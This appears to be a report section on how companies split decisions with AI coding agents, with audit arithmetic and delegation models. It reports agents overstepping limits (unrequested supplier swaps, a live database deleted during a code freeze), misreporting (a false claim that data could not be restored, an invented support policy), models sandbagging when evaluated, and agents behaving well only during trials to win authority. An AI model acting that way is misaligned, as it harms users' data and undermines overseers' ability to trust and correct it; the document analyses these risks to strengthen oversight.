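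Models sometimes change a supplier when nobody has asked them to choose one. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven 2024 models code that already used a particular service and asked them to debug, translate, test, extend or tidy it. In 2% of 571,057 responses, the model replaced the service with another provider's. One of the researchers had asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix missing variables in a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google's paid service, which was clearly outside the request. Some other replacements may have been harder to avoid, since a Python tool may have no equivalent in the language the model was translating into.

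In a small test, 87% of participants accepted the code without directly noticing the replacement. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) also warns that users, especially non-experts, may trust a model's default choices too much.

Other choices are easy to make but hard to reverse. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compares library changes in pull requests by agents and by people on 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Of the versions that agents added or updated to, 2.5% had a publicly known security flaw when they were chosen, compared with 1.6% for people. For 87% of the agents' flawed picks, a safe version already existed. But 37% of those picks could be fixed only by moving to a new major version, which may break the code that uses the library, compared with 13% for people.

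Editing the list of libraries was part of the agents' work, so they had the authority to make these choices. Only about 0.9% of the versions agents picked left the project needing a major upgrade to become safe, compared with 0.2% for people. Singla and colleagues don't know whether the agents and the people had similar tasks, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Actions that destroyed data or made promises

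A few public accounts describe routine work that had much larger consequences. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, wrote on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The deletion was plainly outside the agent's authority. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it unacceptable and said the company was separating test databases from live ones.

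In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, described a less clear case. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website and, against its advice, had decided to manage the site in the same infrastructure configuration as the course platform. While cleaning up duplicates, the agent ran a command that deleted everything in the configuration, including the platform's database. Amazon restored the data about a day later. Grigorev had given the agent permission to run the command, and he blamed himself, but he had wanted to delete only the duplicates.

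In April 2025, an AI support assistant at Cursor, which makes a code editor, told a customer that a policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, corrected the statement publicly, but some users had already said they were cancelling. The assistant was authorized to answer customers but not to set policy. Companies can't always withdraw such a statement. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

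These cases became public because they were unusual, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

### Four remedies and their costs

The table uses the worked example to roughly compare remedies. It keeps b at 60 and assumes that technical needs only the agent can see typically move the right answer for the code by 30 points.

| Arrangement | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses first | 900 |
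| The principal forbids the code to lean at all | 900 |
| The principal settles the contract first | 450 |
| The agent chooses first, but a mismatch costs a tenth as much | 102 |

Deciding the contract first halves the loss. Banning the current supplier's services entirely does no better than leaving the agent free, because it also rules out those services when they are the right technical choice. Deciding the contract first always beats the ban in this model, since the agent can still choose those services when the technical reasons are strong.

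But the principal often can't settle the whole decision early, because prices may not be out yet or she may need to see how the code turns out. She can still settle the part that the agent's work would otherwise decide. For example, the company may not know in October which supplier it will choose in March, but it can decide in October that it wants to be able to leave.

The last row of the table shows the effect of reserving shared interfaces, which weakens the link between the decisions. An interface is a boundary through which two parts of a system work together, such as the one file through which a website stores its photos. If all the code goes through that file, the company can change supplier by rewriting only that file. The figure of 102 doesn't include the cost of building the interface or of having an engineer approve changes to it. Grigorev's two websites shared a configuration,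 and keeping them separate would have confined the damage to the new one.

A third remedy is to let the agent take only reversible steps on its own. The company should judge whether a step is reversible by how much work it would take to undo when the company might want to, which can be much more than it would take today. Replacing a library may take an hour on the first day, but a year later 200 files may rely on it. Data needs a stricter test, because an agent that can delete a database and its backups can make almost any step irreversible. The backups should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

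The fourth remedy is to have the agent stop and ask when a routine step touches a linked item. Telling it to do so isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues tested instructions on a sample of prompts weighted towards known problems. The models replaced the service in about 30% of responses without special instructions, about 20% when told not to change it, and about 10% when told to use the named service. A software check that blocks any pull request adding a new supplier's library would be more reliable.

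Such a check interrupts people, and the evidence conflicts on how often. Twist and Zhang found new libraries in 1.3% of pull requests, with 2,128 library additions in total. Singla and colleagues drew on the same collection of pull requests, and their figures imply about 24,000 additions. They covered more languages, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Twist and Zhang found new libraries in only nine of 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests, which seems very low, so their figure may be an undercount. At 1.3%, an agent that opens 100 pull requests a month would interrupt an engineer once or twice. At ten times that rate, five-minute checks would take her about an hour a month, which is still manageable.

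Companies can also withhold accounts and payment details, but blocking one option can push an agent towards another that also deserves review. In one of Amplifying's runs, the agent didn't use the database service Supabase because only a person could create the account. It wrote its own login system instead, though it arranged the code so that switching to Supabase later would mean replacing a single file.

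### The agent's library and the company's supplier

Suppose the booking company's cloud contract ends in March. In October, the maintenance agent needs a library for storing customers' photos. The current cloud supplier's library is the quickest to use, while a neutral one works with most suppliers but takes longer to set up.

If the engineer is almost certain that the company will renew, it should sign now and let the agent use the supplier's services freely. The remaining measures would then waste money.

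If the choice of supplier is open, the agent can pick any library that works with at least two suppliers on the shortlist. It should ask before it adds a library that works with only one, edits the hosting configuration, opens an account or stores data in a format that only one supplier can read. Software can check most of these conditions. When the agent asks, it should also estimate what reversing the proposed action in March would cost.

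For the photos, an engineer might have the agent put the supplier's library behind a small interface. Suppose the interface costs $600 and would reduce the cost of rewriting the photo code in March from $8,000 to $1,000. If there is a 20% chance that the company moves, the interface saves $1,400 on average, so it is worth building. It isn't worth building if the chance is below about 9%.

The company can also keep a running total of what it would cost to leave the supplier and cap that total at $10,000 until March. If a rival then offers to save the company $30,000, switching still saves at least $20,000. As with the risk points for maintenance work, someone other than the agent should check the estimates.

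The engineer should also protect the facts she will use to choose a supplier. Before the agent refactors the slow booking page, she should measure the page with the current supplier and with each rival, and save the results where the agent can read but not change them. If she measures only afterwards, she will be comparing suppliers on code that the agent wrote for one of them.

Once the company has signed, it can let the agent use the chosen supplier's services again. It should restore the limits well before the next renewal, perhaps a year ahead, because a library the agent adds in the last months of a contract will still be in the code when the company negotiates the next one.

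## Checking the split in use and revising it

When the cloud contract next comes up for renewal, the booking company will have a year of records on its maintenance agent. It can use them to give the agent some decisions that an engineer now reviews, and to take others back. Most companies, though, keep records of finished work, which combines the agent's choices with people's corrections.

### The record before correction

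Suppose the agent makes 1,000 code changes a month and gets 80% of them right. Reviewers catch and fix 180 of the 200 wrong changes, so 98% of the changes that reach customers are right. A manager who sees only the 98% may conclude that the agent no longer needs review. If she stops the reviews, customers will get 200 wrong changes a month instead of 20.

If the agent is right a share s of the time and reviewers catch a share c of its errors, the accuracy of the corrected work is s + (1 − s)c. A high figure can therefore come from a good agent or from good reviewers. If an agent is right 95% of the time and reviewers catch a fifth of its errors, the corrected work is 96% accurate. An agent that is right only 80% of the time will exceed that figure if reviewers catch more than 80% of its errors, but on its own it would make four times as many errors as the first agent.

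The corrected figure also changes little when the agent gets worse. If the first agent's own accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, delivered accuracy falls only from 98% to 97%.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and argues that an agent's authority should depend on its uncorrected record. In his simulations, a rule based on the corrected record gave the agent 36% too much authority. That figure is weak evidence because the simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, including a fixed catch rate and agents that never adapt to their reviewers. His most realistic test reconstructs a software workflow of 2,400 items, in which one stage had an accuracy of 62% before correction and 90% after it. He has no data from a live system and didn't compare his method with strong alternatives. The argument for using the uncorrected record still holds despite these gaps, because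 it depends only on the arithmetic above.

While reviews continue, the corrected figure is still the right measure of what customers get. The two figures together also show how much review the company can drop. By Azevedo's formula, delivering an accuracy of p requires reviewers to check at least a share

(p − s) / ((1 − s)c)

of the changes. With a target of 95%, the first agent needs review on 83% of its changes. If its own accuracy rose to 90%, the share would fall to 56%.

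When people correct one of an agent's decisions, its record on another can improve. Suppose the agent's library updates are right 90% of the time when the tests are right, and wrong whenever the tests are wrong. While engineers correct the agent's test repairs, the tests are right 98% of the time, so about 88% of updates are right. If the company then lets the agent repair tests alone, at 80% accuracy, only 72% of updates are right, although the agent is no worse at updating. After handing over one decision, the company should again measure the agent's accuracy on the decisions that depend on it.

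### Finding the agent's own errors

Reviewers' rejections are a poor substitute for the uncorrected record because they include only the errors that reviewers noticed. In Anthropic's permission study, paid testers rejected just 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Reviewers who rejected errors at that rate would catch 27 of the agent's 200 wrong changes, and the agent would appear to be 97% accurate in the log.

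The company should instead save each proposal before anyone edits it and have an engineer carefully check a random sample, including proposals that somebody has already approved. For each one, she can record what the operation would do and whether it fits the delegated task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, points out that a developer has to judge both. A harmless change that nobody asked for doesn't fit the task, and a test run won't reveal that.

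Two engineers who check the same sample separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose they check 200 proposals, the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The first engineer found six of the second's ten, so she probably catches about 60% of all errors. If her 12 are about 60% of the total, the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both engineers to spot.

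When a decision is a number, such as how many servers to order, the engineer should write down her own choice before she sees the agent's. Suppose she does this for 36 orders, and the agent's are 12 servers higher than hers on average, with a standard deviation of 18 in the differences. The average estimates the agent's bias, with a margin of error of about six servers either way. A cap or a budget can correct a steady bias of 12 but not the scatter, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the squared error, though some of the scatter is the engineer's own.

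### How many decisions to check

If the agent's true error rate is q, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen decisions is (1 − q)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, this chance first drops below 5% when n is 299, so about 300 decisions without an error let the company be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, n checks without an error put the error rate below 3/n with the same confidence. If the engineer finds one error, she needs 473 checks in total to support the same 1% claim, and if she finds two, she needs 628.

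This assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. If she catches half of them, she needs twice as many clean checks. At the testers' catch rate, 300 clean checks would show only that the error rate is below about 7%.

The right standard depends on what a mistake costs, and the earlier formula for approval gates gives the error rate below which the company should stop reviewing. For a reviewer who catches half of all errors:

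| Cost of one mistake | Cost of one review | Error rate below which review doesn't pay | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $4 | 8% | 36 |
| $800 | $4 | 1% | 299 |
| $8,000 | $4 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| $20,000 | $100 | 1% | 299 |

The checks take time too, but the company pays for them once, whereas it pays for reviews on every decision.

Requiring a sample with no errors can fail an agent that meets the standard. An agent with an error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would get through 299 checks without an error only 22% of the time. Repeating the audit until the agent passes makes the test too lenient. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing each audit, but a 46% chance of passing at least one of twelve monthly audits. The company should fix the sample size in advance and count all the results.

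### Rare and serious decisions

The last row of the table could apply to the company's database migrations. If the company runs ten a year, it would need about thirty years to complete 299 without an error.

The agent's much longer record of ordinary changes can hide a high error rate on rarer ones. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 changes in a month are routine and ten affect payments, and the agent gets every routine change right but three of the payment changes wrong. Its overall accuracy is 99.7%. A random sample of 300 changes would miss all three errors about a third of the time. The company would then correctly conclude that the overall error rate is below 1%, while still handing payment changes to an agent that gets three in ten of them wrong.

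Serious actions are rare in practice as well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled agent actions were irreversible. At that rate, a random sample of 300 agent actions would contain two or three irreversible ones on average.

The company should therefore check every payment change and record these changes separately. But ten clean payment changes show only that the error rate is below about 26%. The engineer could gather more evidence by having the agent repeat forty past migrations on copies of the old data. Forty clean runs would show that the error rate is below about 7%, though the agent may behave differently in a rehearsal. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which language models recognised that they were being evaluated, and some deliberately underperformed on tests.

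For most rare decisions, the agent's record will never justify full delegation. A change to the decision itself can, such as a tested backup that makes a mistake easy to undo. Otherwise, the company should keep reviewing these decisions.

### Signs that the split is wrong

An agent can have a low error rate and still be effectively making decisions that the principal meant to keep. One sign is that its advice on those decisions always favours what it has already done. For example, after a year of building around the current supplier's services, it might recommend that supplier in every quarterly review. It may be right, because the code now suits that supplier. To check, the engineer can give a fresh copy of the agent the measurements she saved before the work began. If the copy recommends a rival, the earlier changes have probably settled the question, and the company should stop delegating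 the choices that tie it to one supplier.

She should also note which option she prefers before reading the advice. If the advice never changes her mind, she can do without it. If she follows the advice every time it differs from her own choice, the agent is making the decision.

Another warning sign is a gate that never refuses anything. An audit of the approved proposals shows why. If it finds errors, the reviewer is missing them, and the company needs a better reviewer or fewer requests. If it finds almost none, the gate may be unnecessary. But an agent that expects a review may be holding back its worst proposals, as in Marino's model. The company can test this by removing the gate for a random fifth of proposals and comparing the uncorrected error rates in the two groups.

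The most serious sign is a retained decision with only one workable option left. By then it is too late to fix that round, so the engineer should count the options well before she has to decide. For example, the company might be able to switch to any of three suppliers for less than $10,000 in January, two in June and one in October. When the count drops from three to two, she should check which delegated choices caused it.

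### Moving a decision

A decision can move from advisory or reviewed to delegated when the agent's record on that kind of decision, before human corrections, meets the standard for its stakes, the company can undo mistakes without too much expense or disruption, and the delegated choices won't close off options the principal wants to keep. The company should still check a few decisions after the handover, because otherwise nobody will notice if the agent's decisions get worse.

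Suppose the engineer checks 20 delegated changes a month. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, she has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first month. But she would also see at least one in 18% of months if the rate stayed at 1%, so a single error is usually a weak reason to take the decision back. A better rule is to restore review when she finds at least two errors in the last 60 checks. Three months after the rise, she would have detected it this way 81% of the time, while an agent still at 1% would trigger the rule 12% of the time. A single error is enough to restore review if a repeat would seriously harm the company.

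Azevedo proposes scheduling fuller audits by dividing the agent's margin above the required accuracy by the rate at which its accuracy is falling. An agent that is 98% accurate and loses half a point a month would reach a required minimum of 95% in six months. In his simulations the formula overestimated this time by about 20%, so five months is safer. The method works only for gradual decline. If the company replaces the model behind the agent or gives it new tools, the old accuracy record no longer applies, and the company should restore reviews until it has a new record.

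### How users change an agent's authority in practice

The best data on how people revise an agent's authority come from coding tools. Anthropic studied Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

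Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. The default settings require approval, so some users may have just found the setting they already wanted. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to stay. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The rise in interruptions also can't show whether users caught the errors that mattered.

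Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That is closer to what a company should want, which is better results with less supervision. But Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded, and the success rate reflects results after any human intervention.

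*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had chosen to install a tool that logs their sessions, so they are early adopters. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, whether it wrote all of the code or none of it. They corrected it or complained about its work after roughly 46% of their prompts, and this rate was also similar in every kind of session. Users who let the agent write all the code supervised it about as closely as other users did.

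Security looked worse in those sessions. A scanning tool found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 when people and the agent shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra autonomy caused the flaws. Still, it is a reason to audit the agent's work rather than rely on a user's growing comfort with it.

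The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. They call the difference surprising but don't explain it. A company that relies on its agent to ask when it reaches the limits of its authority should measure how often the agent asks during the company's own work.

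There is less evidence that users take authority back. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a coding agent with adjustable autonomy, reports that developers' preferences may change as they build trust, encounter mistakes or move between tasks with different stakes. It suggests using the history of their interactions to decide when the agent should involve them. However, a system that treated every approval as evidence of competence would learn from careless approvals too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. When developers were asked what would make them grant more autonomy, 66% of responses mentioned reliable work, and 59% mentioned agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

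### When good behaviour earns authority

A trial period tests an agent and may also change its behaviour. Employees often make careful decisions because they hope for more freedom later. Li, Matouschek and Powell analysed this incentive in *Power dynamics in organizations* (2017) and in its 2014 draft, *The Burden of Past Promises*.

In their model, an owner can choose a safe project herself or let an employee choose. Suppose the safe project is worth 2 a month to each of them. The employee's favourite is worth 3 to him and 1 to her, and her favourite is worth 3 to her and 1 to him. Her favourite is available in 80% of months, and only he knows when. If they worked together for a single month, he would pick his own favourite, so she would keep the decision. If he picked hers whenever it was available and his own otherwise, she would average 2.6 a month.

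Picking her project lowers his payoff by 2 that month. Permanent freedom would give him 3 a month, compared with 2 if she always decided. If he values each month at 90% of the one before, the extra 1 a month adds up to 9. So if she were going to decide next month whether to give him permanent freedom, he would pick her project provided that it raised his chance of getting that freedom by at least 2/9, or about 22 percentage points.

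The owner does best by letting the employee choose projects, keeping count of his choices, and delaying any reward or punishment for as long as possible. If he picks her project often enough, she eventually gives him permanent freedom to choose. Otherwise, she takes the decision back for good or ends the relationship. Either way, the firm stops benefiting from what he knows, and in the example her average payoff falls from 2.6 to 1 or 2. Because she can't tell whether he passed over her project or it wasn't available that month, an honest employee can lose his authority through early bad luck.

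The manager would like to break the promise once the employee has earned his freedom. But as Powell explains in Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power*, an employee who can't count on being rewarded has no reason to consider the firm's welfare.

In *Repeated Delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos 2018; journal version 2020), the agent wants to fund every project that comes up. In each period the principal either freezes funding or lets the agent decide. She rewards restraint now by allowing some bad projects later, through a kind of budget that changes over time. She can't commit to such rewards indefinitely, so the agent inevitably loses autonomy. The two models seem to reach different results because breaking a promise has different consequences for the principal. Li and colleagues' owner still earns something from the employee's favourite project, so she prefers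 giving him permanent freedom to ending the relationship. Lipnowski and Ramos's principal can always stop losing money by freezing funding.

Martellini and Menzio find a similar incentive in a model of biased hiring. The threat of losing the decision moves the agent's standards towards the principal's. Once the principal takes the decision away, she hires every applicant.

This applies only to an AI agent that values its future authority or something it could do with it, knows that its present choices affect that authority, and expects to be around to use it. An agent that starts each session with no memory and no interest in later ones meets none of these conditions, although training could give a model such a lasting preference. The chance of being replaced weakens the incentive even for an agent that cares about its future authority. If the company has a one-in-five chance of replacing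 the model each month, each future month is worth at most 80% of the one before. In the example, permanent freedom is then worth at most 4, so a good choice has to raise the chance of getting it by at least 50 percentage points. If the monthly chance of replacement is above one in three, no promise of future freedom is a large enough incentive.

*Relational Delegation* fits such agents better, because only its principal has a long future, and each agent stays within her threshold without expecting a reward. A company can have the same relationship with a series of models if each new model has some reason to believe that the company respects its own limits.

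If an AI agent did want more authority, its trial record would be less reliable. In Li and colleagues' model, the employee picks the owner's project only while he is earning his freedom, and stops once the owner can no longer take it back. An agent that behaved this way would pass an audit during the trial. The booking company should therefore never promise its agent permanent authority over anything. After the handover, it should keep randomly checking the same share of delegated changes and compare the agent's uncorrected error rate with the rate during the trial.
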